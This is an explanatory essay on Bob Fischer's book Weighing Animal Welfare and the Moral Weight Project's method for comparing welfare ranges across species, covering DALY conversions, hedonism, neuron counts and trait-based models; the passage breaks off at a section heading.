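# Weighing Animal Welfare: Bob Fischer's Book on Comparing Well-being Across Species

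## What problem does the book address, and what does it assume?

*Weighing Animal Welfare* (Oxford University Press, 2024) is an open-access book about interspecies welfare comparisons, which are judgements of how well or badly members of one species fare compared with members of another. Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, edited it. The contributors propose a method for making these comparisons and use it to estimate, tentatively, how intensely various animals can feel pleasure and pain relative to humans.

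People who allocate budgets need a way to compare welfare across species. A funder might spend the same money on getting hens out of cages, on better conditions for pigs or farmed fish, or on antimalarial bed nets for children. Animal welfare scientists can say a good deal about how one hen is doing compared with another, but their tools work only within a species. Heather Browning, a philosopher who works on animal welfare, gives the smaller example of someone who has a lion and ten lungfish in their care and wants to spend where it will raise welfare most. That person has to weigh a gain to the lion against a gain to the lungfish. Governments and charities regularly make such choices, and each one presupposes some exchange rate between the welfare of different species.

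Charity evaluators measure how much an intervention helps humans by counting the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) it averts, where one DALY is one lost year of healthy human life. In *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted*, Fischer (2023) works out what would follow from scoring hens on the same scale. A broken femur scores about 0.3 in a human, and most hens in conventional cages have fractures of the keel, or breastbone. A year in a cage would therefore score at least 0.3, making it at least as bad as losing roughly four months of healthy human life. Campaigns to get food companies to drop cages are cheap per hen. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy reported that, if a year of chicken life counts the same as a year of human life, such campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities.

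Many people conclude that something went wrong in the conversion. One problem is that DALYs measure health, and a healthy person in mourning can have very poor welfare. But people mainly suspect that a hen with a broken keel is not as badly off as a human with a broken leg, because a hen's life can't go as well or as badly as a human's. If so, Fischer notes, the right score might be 0.00003 instead of 0.3. Those scores differ by four orders of magnitude, and nobody had a principled way to decide where in that range the right one falls.

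### From research project to book

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, published five reports on the subject in 2020 and launched its Moral Weight Project in May 2021. Much of the book's material first appeared online in Rethink Priorities' *The Moral Weight Project Sequence*. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the project ended in February 2023 and that the team spent the next year and a half on the book. They added a great deal and tried to make a better case for the method, but did not change its basics.

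Fischer is the editor because he led the project. The contributors include philosophers, neuroscientists, comparative psychologists and animal welfare scientists. Fischer (2024) explains in *Weighing animal welfare* that they did not all sign as joint authors because some of them deserve credit for particular contributions. The book is still a joint argument, unlike most edited volumes.

Fischer wrote the first chapter, on the problem and the assumptions. He wrote the second, which defines welfare ranges, with the philosopher Travis Timmerman. The next three chapters deal with simpler answers. In chapter 3, Timmerman replies to Tatjana Višak's arguments that all welfare ranges are the same. In chapter 4, he and two colleagues discuss whether to trust intuition, and in chapter 5, Adam Shriver examines neuron counts. Chapter 6 is about whether the intensity of valenced experience (experience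 that feels good or bad to the one who has it) differs between species. Chapter 7 explains the method, chapter 8 gives the estimates, and chapter 9 discusses objections and possible improvements.

### Ranges, capacities and weights

An individual's welfare range is the difference between the best welfare that individual can have at a given time, which is a positive number, and the worst, which is a negative one. The project expresses this range relative to a human's, so a range of 0.1 is a tenth of the human range.

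The project's posts define capacity for welfare as the welfare range multiplied by lifespan, though Fischer used the phrase more loosely, for the range itself, when announcing the book. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he compared individuals to buckets and welfare to water, and said that some buckets may be bigger than others. A moral weight is the factor that makes the estimated impact of helping an animal comparable with that of helping a human. Deriving that weight from the size of the bucket requires further moral assumptions.

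A welfare range does not measure how much welfare an animal actually has. A hen near the bottom of a small range can be worse off than a person in the middle of a large one. Nor does it measure how much people care about chickens. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* uses the buckets to show that an individual with a larger range has more welfare at stake but does not thereby matter more. Ranges belong to individuals rather than species, so "the chicken's range" is shorthand for the average over chickens.

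Fischer and Timmerman use the word "can" narrowly, to cover only what they call "realistic biological possibilities". These are roughly the ways things could realistically turn out for an individual, given the best biological theories and what is known about the animal. The restriction matters because it is logically possible for a hen to feel almost anything, and perhaps physically possible too, with enough changes to its brain. They admit that their definition leaves plenty of room for dispute about particular cases, but defend it as better than the alternative, which they say is armchair speculation.

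Converting welfare into DALYs requires a second, narrower reading of the welfare range. On this reading, the "best" human state is the average welfare of the average human in full health, and the moment of holding one's newborn child lies above it. Fischer told 80,000 Hours that he has no idea how to compare a person's experience on MDMA with a chicken's enjoyment of corn, and that in practice the project looks at the typical range. The two readings have different endpoints, since an hour of ecstasy is a realistic biological possibility for a human but lies above that average. Anyone who uses a welfare range in a cost-effectiveness estimate is relying on the second reading.

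### A hen leaves a cage

Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with made-up numbers. Suppose a hen's welfare range is 10% of a human's and that, averaged over a year, a hen in a conventional cage is halfway from neutral to the worst welfare she can have, while a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way there.

If the human range runs from -50 to 50 and the hen's from -5 to 5, the caged hen is at -2.5 and the cage-free hen at -1.25, a gain of 1.25 units for a year. By stipulation, averting a DALY saves the positive half of the human range for a year, which is 50 units. Dividing 1.25 by 50 gives 0.025 DALYs per hen per year, so moving forty hens from cages to cage-free housing for a year does as much good as adding one year of healthy human life.

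The answer depends on where zero falls. Fischer's 2023 article uses the same hen and cages but gets 0.0125, because it follows the DALY framework in assuming that no human state is worse than death. Its human range therefore runs from 0 to 100, which makes a DALY worth twice as many units.

The hen's zero point might also move. Perhaps hens can suffer much more than they can flourish, and their range runs from -9 to 1. Its length is still 10, so the relative welfare range is still 10%. Rethink Priorities states that the benefit of leaving the cage then rises from 0.025 to 0.225 DALYs, but the second figure should be 0.0225, because a quarter of 9 is 2.25 units and the human scale given for this case runs from 0 to 100.

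| Human range | Hen's range | DALYs averted per hen per year |
|---|---|---|
| -50 to 50 | -5 to 5 | 0.025 |
| 0 to 100 | -5 to 5 | 0.0125 |
| -50 to 50 | -9 to 1 | 0.045 |
| 0 to 100 | -9 to 1 | 0.0225 |

If the human scale is held fixed, the skew multiplies the benefit by 1.8 rather than nine. The skew can at most double the benefit, because half of a symmetrical range is already below zero. So for this sort of question, symmetry matters much less than the published figure implies.

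Whether welfare ranges are symmetrical around zero matters more when one kind of animal replaces another. Lizka, a commenter on the estimates, imagined two animals at the very bottom of their ranges, the first with twice the range of the second. If the ranges are symmetrical, say -10 to 10 and -5 to 5, replacing the first animal with the second reduces suffering. If they are -2 to 18 and -9 to 1, the swap makes things worse. Fischer accepted the point and gave laboratory animals as a real example, since many people think researchers should experiment on fruit flies before pigs.

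### Three chickens and one person

The project's middle estimate of a chicken's welfare range is about a third of a human's. This means that the best and worst a chicken can feel at a given moment are about a third as intense as the best and worst a human can feel, with "best" in the restricted sense above. Readers quickly inferred that three chickens equal one person, but Rethink Priorities rejects this because the range compares moments, and comparing whole individuals also requires accounting for lifespan. For example, an animal with half the human range that lives 10 years has one sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives 80 years.

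Even that fraction is seldom useful, because funders rarely choose between creating a chicken and creating a person. They usually have to compare relieving some months of suffering with saving some years of life, which requires knowing the welfare range and the size of the improvement.

That "no" is conditional, however. When a commenter asked whether one person was therefore worth around 50 chickens, Fischer agreed that this follows if you measure your value purely by the welfare you can generate, understand welfare as intensity of pleasure and pain, weigh the two equally, and ignore indirect effects. The exchange rate depends on these four premises as well as the welfare estimate, so someone who finds it absurd can question the premises before questioning the biology behind the estimate.

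### Does it matter if hedonism is false?

The project began from four assumptions. The first is utilitarianism, the view that one ought to maximise expected utility. The second is hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of valenced experiences. The third is valence symmetry, which means that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts in opposite directions. This doesn't imply that an animal's best state is as far above zero as its worst is below. The fourth is unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. A section of the book's first chapter explains why some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to.

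Of the book's assumptions, hedonism looks most likely to favour animals. If friendship, knowledge and meaningful work are also good in themselves, humans can have a great deal of good that hens can't. That view has strong intuitive support. *Lopsided Lives* (2017) starts from two lives with equal pleasure, one of them far richer in knowledge and friendship, and most people would call the richer life better. Fischer's team now thinks that rejecting hedonism should cut the animal figures by about two thirds and not by much more. Before looking into it, they expected that the choice between theories of welfare could shift the estimates by orders of magnitude.

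The argument rests on a thought experiment from Rethink Priorities. Tortured Tim is in extreme physical pain, but he still has friends, love, knowledge and skills. His life at that moment is surely not good on balance. If it were, it would be rational for him to choose an extra day of torture over dying a day sooner.

The hedonic part of a human's range has size H and runs from -H/2 to H/2, and non-hedonic goods can add at most G. Tim is at -H/2. If all of G would still leave him below zero, then G is less than H/2, and the full range is less than 1.5H. But torture also destroys some non-hedonic goods, such as the exercise of autonomy. If half of them survive, we know only that half of G fails to lift Tim above zero, so G could be as large as H, and the full range as large as 2H. There may also be non-hedonic bads, such as being violated. If these mirror the goods, they could add as much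 as another H, for a total of 3H.

So a human's range could be three times what hedonism implies. If a chicken has a tenth of a human's hedonic range and none of the other goods or bads, its relative range falls by two thirds, from 0.1 to about 0.03. To be cautious, the team also allows for a factor of ten, which would cut the relative range by 90%.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that half the goods survive. If a share s survives, the same reasoning allows a total range of up to (1 + 1/s) times H, which is 3H when s is one half and 10H when s is one ninth. People who think agony removes nearly all the other goods in a life can therefore accept the verdict on Tim and still hold that hedonism understates the human range tenfold.

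In the best reply below the post, a commenter named Leonard argued along these lines using the experience machine, a device that supplies any experience you like, none of it real. Sarah can choose perfect bliss in the machine or a moderately good life outside it, with a limited amount of non-hedonic goods. Many people think she should stay out, which would mean that a limited amount of those goods can outweigh the greatest possible pleasure. Fischer answered that this fits the threefold estimate. If pleasure and pain range from -100 to 100 and total welfare from -300 to 300, the machine gives Sarah 100. An ordinary life with 25 units of pleasure and half of the 200 available units of non-hedonic good gives her 125, so she is right to refuse the machine.

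Leonard replied by asking how close an ordinary life comes to having all the possible non-hedonic good. This seems to be the crux, and nobody has a way to measure what fraction an ordinary life has. Suppose Sarah's life outside has 10 units of pleasure. If it also has half of the possible non-hedonic good, her refusal makes sense as long as the possible total is at least 180 units, and the threefold estimate still holds. If it has only a tenth, the total must be at least 900 units, and the full human range is ten times the hedonic one, assuming the possible non-hedonic bads are as large as the goods.

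Leonard also conceded that the objection may make little practical difference, since the decisions at issue mostly concern animal suffering. This concedes too much, because the alternative is often saving a child's life, and a year of that life contains the goods that non-hedonists care about. Another commenter challenged the verdict on Tim directly by giving his pain a purpose. In this version, Tim has frostbite on a trek to the North Pole with his oldest friends, after training for it for years. Some people will say that Tim is doing well in this case.

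Given the team's premises, two thirds is therefore a reasonable central guess but a poor upper limit, and the cautious factor of ten is easier to defend.

### Does everyone's welfare count the same?

Opponents of unitarianism accept hierarchicalism, the view that some individuals' welfare, or some kinds of welfare, count for more than others. Rethink Priorities' 2020 report *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* offers a unit both camps can use. This unit, status-adjusted welfare, is an individual's welfare multiplied by their moral status, which unitarians set to one for everyone.

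Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) makes the fullest case for unequal multipliers, and its strongest argument is about distribution. Many people believe that those with less welfare have a stronger claim to help. But even the best mouse life presumably contains far less welfare than an ordinary human life. If welfare counts the same wherever it occurs, mice are among the worst-off beings, and people owe them vast amounts of help, ahead of most poor humans. Kagan finds this conclusion unbelievable and avoids it by holding that the mouse's lower status weakens its claim. It is also natural for status to come in degrees if capacities such as self-awareness, planning and autonomy help explain why persons have a special status at all, and animals have those capacities to different degrees.

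A utilitarian can dismiss the first argument, because utilitarianism has no principle that favours the worse off. This reply defends the project on its own utilitarian terms, but it gives readers who care about equality no reason to dismiss the argument.

Fischer replies that any trait said to make a human's welfare matter more may only show that the human has more welfare at stake. For instance, an injury may ruin more for someone who makes richer plans. The hierarchicalist counts such a trait twice, first in measuring the size of the interest and again in weighting it. Fischer adds that, for any such trait, some humans lack it and some animals have it. A hierarchy based on traits will therefore rank some humans below others, which most people reject, and one based on species will be arbitrary.

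The double-counting objection is good but not decisive. The same trait may count twice if there is an independent reason for counting it the second time, and the distribution argument is meant to provide one. The overlap between species is a harder problem for Kagan, though he accepts that status depends on psychology rather than species.

Fischer's third argument is practical. To find out how steep a discount people would really endorse, he suggests looking for humans whose welfare would be discounted on the same basis or, if there are none, sympathetic animals such as cats and dogs. He expects that people would then accept only modest discounts. He may be right, but this is a prediction about people's intuitions, to which he gives little weight elsewhere in the project.

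How much these adjustments change a decision depends on the initial margin between the options. Karnofsky's figure favours the hen campaigns over bed nets by 10,000 to one, assuming equal weight for chickens and humans. A welfare range of one tenth for chickens reduces the margin to 1,000 to one. The cautious allowance for non-hedonic goods reduces it to 100, and a tenfold discount for hens' lower moral status reduces it to 10, which still favours the hen campaigns. To reverse the result, a hierarchicalist would need a status discount of more than a hundredfold, and even Kagan's arguments don't establish a specific figure. If the initial margin were 50 to one, the same discounts would put bed nets well ahead.

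## Why not assume equal ranges, trust intuition or count neurons?

Any of these shortcuts would give a funder an exchange rate between hens and people without much study of hens, but the rates are very different. If all welfare ranges are equal, Karnofsky's margin of 10,000 to one in favour of the hen campaigns stands. If ranges are proportional to neurons, a chicken's is about 1/390 of a human's, and the margin shrinks to about 26 to one. Intuition gives no fixed number, though many people's intuitions would make the margin smaller still. Fischer and his colleagues don't accept any of these as the answer. They think that ranges may well differ between species, and that estimating the differences requires evidence about many traits.

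### Equal ranges

Tatjana Višak argues in *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022) that all welfare subjects have the same capacity for welfare, whatever their cognitive abilities. On her view, a happy mouse can be as well off at any given moment as a happy human. But she thinks lifespan matters, so a cat that is as happy as its owner from moment to moment has less welfare over its life because it dies sooner.

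Part of her case for equal capacities rests on how animal welfare scientists talk. As she reads them, they judge an animal's welfare by how much of its achievable good it gets. Welfare is then a percentage with a maximum of 100% for every animal, so all animals have the same capacity for it. Fischer and Timmerman (2024), in their review of *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, see no reason to defer to these scientists on what welfare is. The scientists want to improve husbandry one species at a time, and a percentage is enough for that.

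Višak also finds the percentage idea in philosophical theories of welfare. Peter Sandøe, for instance, says a subject's welfare depends on how well its situation, as it sees it, matches its preferences. Višak takes this to mean that the number and strength of the preferences don't matter, so an animal with two preferences, both satisfied, is as well off as a person with two hundred, all satisfied. Fischer and Timmerman think she misreads Sandøe. They take him to be describing how close a subject comes to its own maximum, without taking a stance on how high that maximum is.

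Fischer and Timmerman also offer a counterexample to the percentage view itself. Elderly Eileen has many strong desires, all satisfied, and one unsatisfied desire: she would very mildly like the Phoenix Suns to win the basketball championship, and they never will. She can take a pill that makes her mildly want the Suns to lose and removes all her other desires. If she starts with 1,000 desires, the pill takes her from 99.9% satisfied to 100%. The percentage view implies that she should take it for her own good, which is absurd. They argue that any view of this form has the same problem, because losing almost everything good in a life can raise the fraction achieved.

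Višak could answer that Eileen should judge the pill by her current desires, nearly all of which it would destroy. That would explain why she should refuse it, but on the percentage view she would still be better off after taking it. According to Faria's (2024) review of *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, Višak holds that facts about welfare bear directly on what there is reason to do. So Višak can't easily say that the pill improves Eileen's welfare but that this gives her no reason to take it.

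Eileen's case has little force against a hedonist, however, and the book assumes hedonism. Višak's evolutionary argument matters more for the book's estimates. She suggests that pleasure and pain help an animal pick out the actions that keep it alive and meet its needs. They track how useful an action is relative to the animal's other options, and every animal has better and worse options. So she thinks it wouldn't make sense for one species to feel things only mildly while another feels them extremely.

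Fischer and Timmerman reply that an owl has extraordinary vision, while a naked mole rat can barely tell light from dark. Both visual systems track what is useful to the animal, but nobody thinks they are equally useful. Evolution doesn't generally give different species equally useful capacities, so a shared function is no evidence of equal ranges.

Višak has a better answer here than she has about Eileen. Sharper eyes are useful because there is more in the world to see, whereas a signal that only ranks options works no better when it is more intense. Faria suggests a similar defence of Višak's view: the sources and processing of pleasure differ between species, but the basic hedonic capacity stays similar because it does the same job. But if only the ranking matters, natural selection doesn't act on intensity, and species could have ended up with different intensities by accident. The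 defence therefore removes one reason to expect differences but gives no reason to expect equality. Even among humans, as Faria notes, sensitivity to pain varies a good deal. Fischer and Timmerman conclude only that Višak's arguments fail, and allow that her view could still be true.

### What intuition is worth

Most people would dismiss that possibility on the basis of an uncalibrated intuition. Forecasters can learn to trust their hunches because they make predictions, see how they turn out and adjust. Fischer points out in *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* that nobody gets this kind of feedback about the intensity of a hen's pain. A large literature documents how irrelevant factors sway uncalibrated intuitions.

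Intuitions probably go wrong in part because people confuse the variety of feelings with their intensity. Humans probably have feelings that chickens lack, such as those that go with romantic love. But a welfare range depends on how intense an animal's feelings can get, and at any given moment the pain of losing a friend isn't necessarily more intense than the pain of breaking a limb. People may also reason that because they can't imagine being a chicken, a chicken's pain must be very different from their own, and therefore weaker, but neither conclusion follows. Fischer adds that excruciating pain overwhelms a person's other mental abilities, so humans may be most like other animals when they are in extreme pain.

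Experiments have also found evidence of bias. In a study Fischer describes, Bratanova and colleagues (2011) told participants about a marsupial from Papua New Guinea and suggested to some of them that people hunt it for food. That suggestion alone led them to judge the animal less likely to be able to suffer and less deserving of moral concern. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, review evidence that mere species membership shapes a significant part of people's intuitions about the moral status of humans. This evidence concerns moral status rather than welfare ranges, but someone who feels that a hen matters less may not know whether the feeling is about the hen's moral status or its welfare range.

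These findings make it likely that intuition understates what animals feel, but they don't show by how much. A person could accept all of them and still think that chickens feel less than humans do, though it would be hard to be confident about that.

### Results that look too good for animals

Fischer argues that even if the project's method implied that chickens and humans have the same welfare range, that result alone would not be a reason to think that the method or hedonism is wrong.

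Some people would object to the result because a utilitarian who believed it would probably have to move a great deal of money from humans to animals. Fischer blames utilitarianism for this. Utilitarians look only at outcomes, care only about welfare, give no priority to humans and add up welfare across billions of animals, so they would probably reach radical conclusions even if animals' ranges were much smaller than humans'.

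Višak faces a similar objection about insects. If an insect can be as well off as a human, perhaps people should promote climate change so that there will be more insects. She answers that bringing happy insects into existence doesn't benefit them, because existing and never existing can't be compared in terms of what is good for an individual. Faria's simpler answer is that most insects die young and painfully, so a larger population would probably contain more misery. Both answers keep the assumption of equal ranges and reject a different premise.

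A critic could say that when several premises lead to an unbelievable conclusion, we should reject the weakest one, and that the welfare estimate is weaker than utilitarianism. Fischer thinks this is circular. Part of the support for utilitarianism is that it fits common judgements about right and wrong, and if it fits them only when animals have small welfare ranges, the critic has assumed the conclusion. Fischer concedes in a note that this reply doesn't work against people who accept utilitarianism on other grounds, such as views about rational choice. He also compares the critic to someone who denies that people are dying of preventable diseases because that might give us demanding duties to help.

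That comparison is only partly right. Discomfort about budgets is no evidence about what hens feel. But health officials can count deaths, whereas nobody can check an estimated welfare range against a measured one, so the project's method is as uncalibrated as the intuitions it is meant to replace. Fischer is right that a surprising answer isn't enough to refute the method, but someone who thought equal ranges unlikely because of what they know about hens, rather than because of where the money would go, can reasonably trust the method less when it produces them.

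### Counting neurons

Neuron counts seem more objective because scientists can estimate them. They also rank species much as most people would, with humans first, followed by chimpanzees, dogs, chickens and fruit flies. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears have proposed using them to estimate potential well-being across species, much as economists use consumption as a rough measure of human well-being. In a draft of *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill offered them as a very rough heuristic and concluded that the combined interests of farmed animals are fairly small compared with those of humans.

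In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, the report that preceded his chapter, Shriver shows how weighting welfare by neuron count would work. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so a unit of human welfare counts for about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. Suppose you can raise the welfare of either ten humans or 5,000 chickens by two points each, with the chickens' points measured on their own scale. The humans gain 20 units. Shriver puts the chickens' gain at 12.82 and concludes that the humans should come first, but he counts one point per chicken instead of two. The correct figure is 25.64, so the chickens should come first. Even on this measure, which strongly favours humans, helping more than about 3,900 chickens does more good than helping ten humans by the same amount each.

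It is harder to explain why more neurons should mean stronger feelings, and Shriver found surprisingly few explicit arguments that they do. The number of neurons alone doesn't determine how much information a brain can process, which also depends on the connections between neurons, how fast they fire and how far apart they are. Birds, which have to stay light enough to fly, tend to have smaller neurons, and small brains can sustain more computation for their size than large ones. Large animals also need extra neurons just to sense and move their bodies. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, so taking the measure literally would mean giving them about three times the human welfare range.

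More processing power also doesn't necessarily mean stronger feelings, because many neurons play no part in making an experience pleasant or unpleasant. Shriver looks for evidence that having more of the relevant neurons makes feelings stronger, and finds no clear pattern. Some studies link greater pain sensitivity to a thicker cortex in certain regions, but studies of chronic pain most often report that regions associated with pain have shrunk. In 2013 Wager and colleagues trained an algorithm to detect acute physical pain from brain scans with over 90% accuracy, and the pattern it used included decreases in activity as well as increases. Researchers also can't scan two people and conclude that the one with more active neurons is in more pain.

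Shriver makes the same point more directly by imagining that we replace one direct connection in a small neural network with a chain of five neurons, each of which always triggers the next. The network would then have 62.5% more neurons but do exactly what it did before. It's hard to believe that it could suffer 62.5% more.

Defenders of neuron counts can reply that real brains prune idle neurons, so an animal with more neurons usually uses them. They can also reply that the brain scans compare only humans, whose neuron counts differ far less from one another than from a hen's. Shriver grants both points. His evidence is therefore strong against a proportional relationship but weak against a loose one. But a loose relationship doesn't yield the figure of 390, and counting neurons was appealing because it seemed to provide such a figure.

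Some people defend counting neurons with two doubtful claims, that more neurons make an animal smarter and that smarter animals matter more. Bees do surprisingly sophisticated things with very few neurons, and hardly anyone thinks a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test.

Shriver still thinks weighting animals by neuron count is better than ignoring them, as economists normally do. But if the project's middle estimate for chickens is roughly right, the neuron-count weight of 1/390 is about 130 times too low. Shriver also thinks neuron counts can serve as one piece of evidence among several, which is how the book's final model treats them.

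### Why intensity might vary

Doubts about neuron counts don't make equal ranges any more likely. Schukraft's 2020 report *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species*, which shares its title with the book's sixth chapter, argues that equal ranges would be surprising. Animals differ in their senses, nervous systems, and cognitive, emotional and social complexity, and at least some of this variation probably affects how intensely they can feel. But it's hard to say whether some of these differences increase or decrease that intensity.

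Rethink Priorities (2020) lists some aspects of cognitive sophistication as widening the range of intensity an animal can experience and others as narrowing it. People can use their intelligence to blunt intense suffering in ways that other animals may not be able to. Intelligence can also make strong feelings less necessary. A human can reason that a hot stove is best avoided in future, while a chicken may need more pain to learn the same thing. Fischer notes that more than one evolutionary biologist has entertained this idea, which would mean that less intelligent animals feel more intense pain.

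Rethink Priorities finds that affective complexity, the richness of an animal's emotional life, generally goes with a wider welfare range, but it might only add detail within the same range. The philosopher Henry Shevlin distinguishes two hypotheses. On the expansion hypothesis, finer discrimination pushes the best and worst feelings further apart. On the compression hypothesis, the best and worst feelings stay the same and the animal distinguishes more steps between them. For example, one species might distinguish 99 grades of pain short of the worst and another only three, with the worst pain equally bad for both. Fischer leaves open which hypothesis is true. If the compression hypothesis is, then evidence that humans make finer emotional distinctions than hens has no bearing on their relative welfare ranges.

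The evolutionary role of valence doesn't settle whether humans can feel more intensely than chickens. One theory is that pleasure and pain represent information about threats and benefits to survival. Humans can represent far more of this information than chickens, but a person in pain doesn't obviously learn more about how serious the damage is. Another theory is that valence is a common currency for ranking options. Fischer notes that humans may be able to hold only about four items in mind at once, which leaves little room for a difference between humans and chickens. This argument is weak, because we can infer little about how strongly an animal can feel about an option from how many options it can compare. A third theory is that valence helps animals learn, but it's not clear that chickens have less to gain from lasting lessons than humans do.

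Fischer has a better argument against the idea that new mental abilities brought more intense feelings. If evolution had added new levels of intensity because they were useful alongside those abilities, the most intense feelings should be about the things the abilities are for, so people should find it agonising to neglect next year's food supply. But the most intense pains still come from injury, hunger and thirst, and the most intense pleasures from things like food and sex, as in other species. This counts against one way humans could have acquired a wider range. Stronger feelings could still have come as a by-product of more complex brains, but Fischer sets this possibility aside because he sees no obvious reason to believe it.

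All such arguments depend on how closely natural selection fits feelings to an animal's needs. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, criticises one that assumes a very close fit. According to this argument, evolution would have dulled any suffering an animal can hardly avoid, because pain has drawbacks and brings little benefit when the animal can't act on it. The idea that chickens need stronger pain than humans do in order to learn also assumes that evolution matches the strength of a feeling to the need for it.

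Rethink Priorities is most confident about mammals. Humans probably have roughly the same range of intensity as other mammals, and no animal species is likely to have only extraordinarily mild experiences. There is much less research on what animals other than mammals can do, and it's unclear how far analogies with human experience hold for more distant relatives. Chickens, fish and shrimp, the animals people farm in the largest numbers, are all in this less certain group.

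## How does the book estimate welfare ranges, and what numbers does it reach?

Nobody can directly measure how intensely a hen or a shrimp feels pain, so Fischer's team uses proxies, which are observable traits that may be evidence of that intensity. The team starts from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, chooses traits that fit those theories, and searches the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. It then compares each animal's traits with a human's, using several models because nobody knows the right way to turn traits into intensities. It combines the models' estimates and lowers the result to account for the chance that the animal isn't sentient.

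Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* documents the calculation behind the project's 2023 figures. The book uses the same basic method but reaches different figures, so some of the 2023 settings must have changed.

### Choosing the traits

Pleasure and pain may serve to represent threats and benefits, to rank options or to help with learning. On any of these views, an animal might feel more intensely if it represents the world in more detail, makes more complex decisions or has a richer emotional life. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 traits that may bear on how intensely an animal feels. Some are cognitive, such as reversal learning, the ability to switch to a new behaviour when the old one stops bringing a reward. Others are emotional, such as anxiety-like behaviour, and a few are physiological.

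Emotional variety is on the list because feelings might add together. If they do, an animal that is ashamed while in maximal pain is worse off than one that is only in maximal pain, so the capacity for shame widens its welfare range. If maximal pain instead blocks out all other feelings, the capacity for shame doesn't affect the range. Rethink Priorities doubts that feelings add together but gives the idea some credence.

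The team kept any trait that matters on some version of hedonism or some theory of valence, because it couldn't check independently which traits were informative. This is reasonable, but irrelevant traits still affect the result. A trait that nearly every animal has raises all the estimates towards the human level, and one that only humans have lowers them.

### Reading the literature

The team of 11 included two entomologists, two fish welfare researchers and two comparative psychologists, one an expert on birds and the other on cephalopods. Reviewers looked for evidence of each trait in each of 11 farmed species, starting with studies of the species itself, then of its family, then of its order. They aimed to spend an hour on each trait for each species and often spent two or three.

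The reviewers then chose one of five grades for how likely the animals were to have the trait. "Likely no" meant a probability of at most 25%, "lean no" 25% to 50%, "lean yes" 50% to 75%, and "likely yes" more than 75%. "Unknown" nominally meant 50%, and reviewers used it when they found no fairly direct evidence.

In the first round, honey bees got a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C), while pigs got a "lean no". The reviewers had held the two species to different standards, so the team moved pigs up to "lean yes". Applying the stricter standard to both species would have been just as consistent, but it would have lowered the bees' score instead of raising the pigs'. New reviewers later rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. They changed a few unknowns to "lean yes" but reversed no positive or negative grades.

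The grades record only whether an animal has a trait, so chickens can get as much credit for parental care as humans do. This probably favours animals, since humans often have more elaborate versions of these traits. Rethink Priorities accepts that the grades are coarse and says the estimates could change significantly if, for example, shrimp were found to reach only the second of ten levels of reversal learning.

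### When nobody has looked

In the 2023 calculation, an unknown trait counts as absent. Suppose there are 100 equally important traits, and an animal has 50 of them, lacks 20 and has not been studied for the other 30. Its score is 50%. Giving each unknown trait its nominal 50% chance of being present would raise the score to 65%. The rule generally lowers the estimates, most of all for invertebrates, which scientists have studied least.

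Under this rule, a "lean no" gives an animal a 37.5% chance of having the trait, on average, while an unknown gives it no chance. A study suggesting that shrimp probably lack a previously unstudied ability would therefore usually raise the estimate for shrimp, and a low estimate may only reflect a lack of research.

The estimates could still be too high, because the literature review found few negative results even though many animals probably lack many of the traits. Researchers tend to study abilities they expect to find, and positive results are easier to publish. Rethink Priorities considers this a good objection and accepts that a discount of 25% to 50% might make sense, but not 90%. Even the smaller discount is too large if the only problem is missing negative results, because the unstudied traits already count as zeros. The better reason for a discount is that some of the positive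 grades may be wrong.

### Turning traits into a range

Duffy's simulation runs 10,000 times for each species. In each run, it draws a probability for each trait from the band for that trait's grade, then uses that probability to determine at random whether the animal has the trait. Traits that the team is highly confident about count five times as much as the others. The simulation assumes that humans have every trait.

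Eight models turn these results into welfare ranges. The simplest adds up the animal's traits and divides by the human total, and another does the same using only the high-confidence traits. A third cubes the totals before comparing them, which makes any shortfall count for more. The pleasure-and-pain-centric model counts only traits connected with feeling. The undiluted experience model divides those traits by the cognitive ones, on the idea that more cognition dilutes feelings. A ninth model uses neuron counts, despite the team's doubts about them, and all nine models get equal weight.

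These models can disagree widely. For example, humans might have 100 equally important traits, 40 to do with feeling and 60 with thinking, while an animal has 30 of the feeling traits and 20 of the thinking traits. The animal has half of the human traits, so the simplest model gives it a range of 0.5. The model that cubes this proportion gives 0.125. The undiluted experience model divides the number of feeling traits by the number of thinking traits, which gives 30/20 for the animal and 40/60 for humans, so the animal's range is 2.25 times the human one.

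If the animal has a 50% chance of being sentient, these figures fall to 0.25, 0.0625 and 1.125. Their median is 0.25, but one model's high result raises the mean to 0.48. Adding a neuron-count model that gives almost zero would reduce the median to 0.16 and the mean to 0.36.

The example also shows that counting unknown traits as absent isn't always cautious, because in the undiluted experience model, lacking a thinking trait makes an animal's range larger. This may help explain why the 2023 interval for shrimp, a poorly studied animal, extends above the human range.

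The team left out four models it had considered. One used measured quantities instead of grades but had too many gaps. Two relied on assumptions beyond the project's own. The team dropped the fourth, on which all welfare ranges are equal, because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favour of animals. That reason concerns presentation rather than evidence, since Fischer and Timmerman allow that welfare ranges could be equal. Giving the equality model a one-tenth share would have raised the 2023 mean for chickens from 0.33 to about 0.38.

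Before applying the sentience discount, the team adjusts for how fast animals experience time. It uses the flicker-fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady, which is higher in some animals than in humans. Schukraft had estimated about a 70% chance that there are morally relevant differences in the speed of experience, and about a 40% chance that flicker-fusion frequency roughly tracks them. Multiplying these gives 28%, so the team raises its estimate by 28% for an animal with twice the human frequency. This adjustment fits awkwardly with the definition of a welfare range, which concerns how good or bad a single moment can be, not how many moments fit into a second.

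### The chance that nobody is suffering

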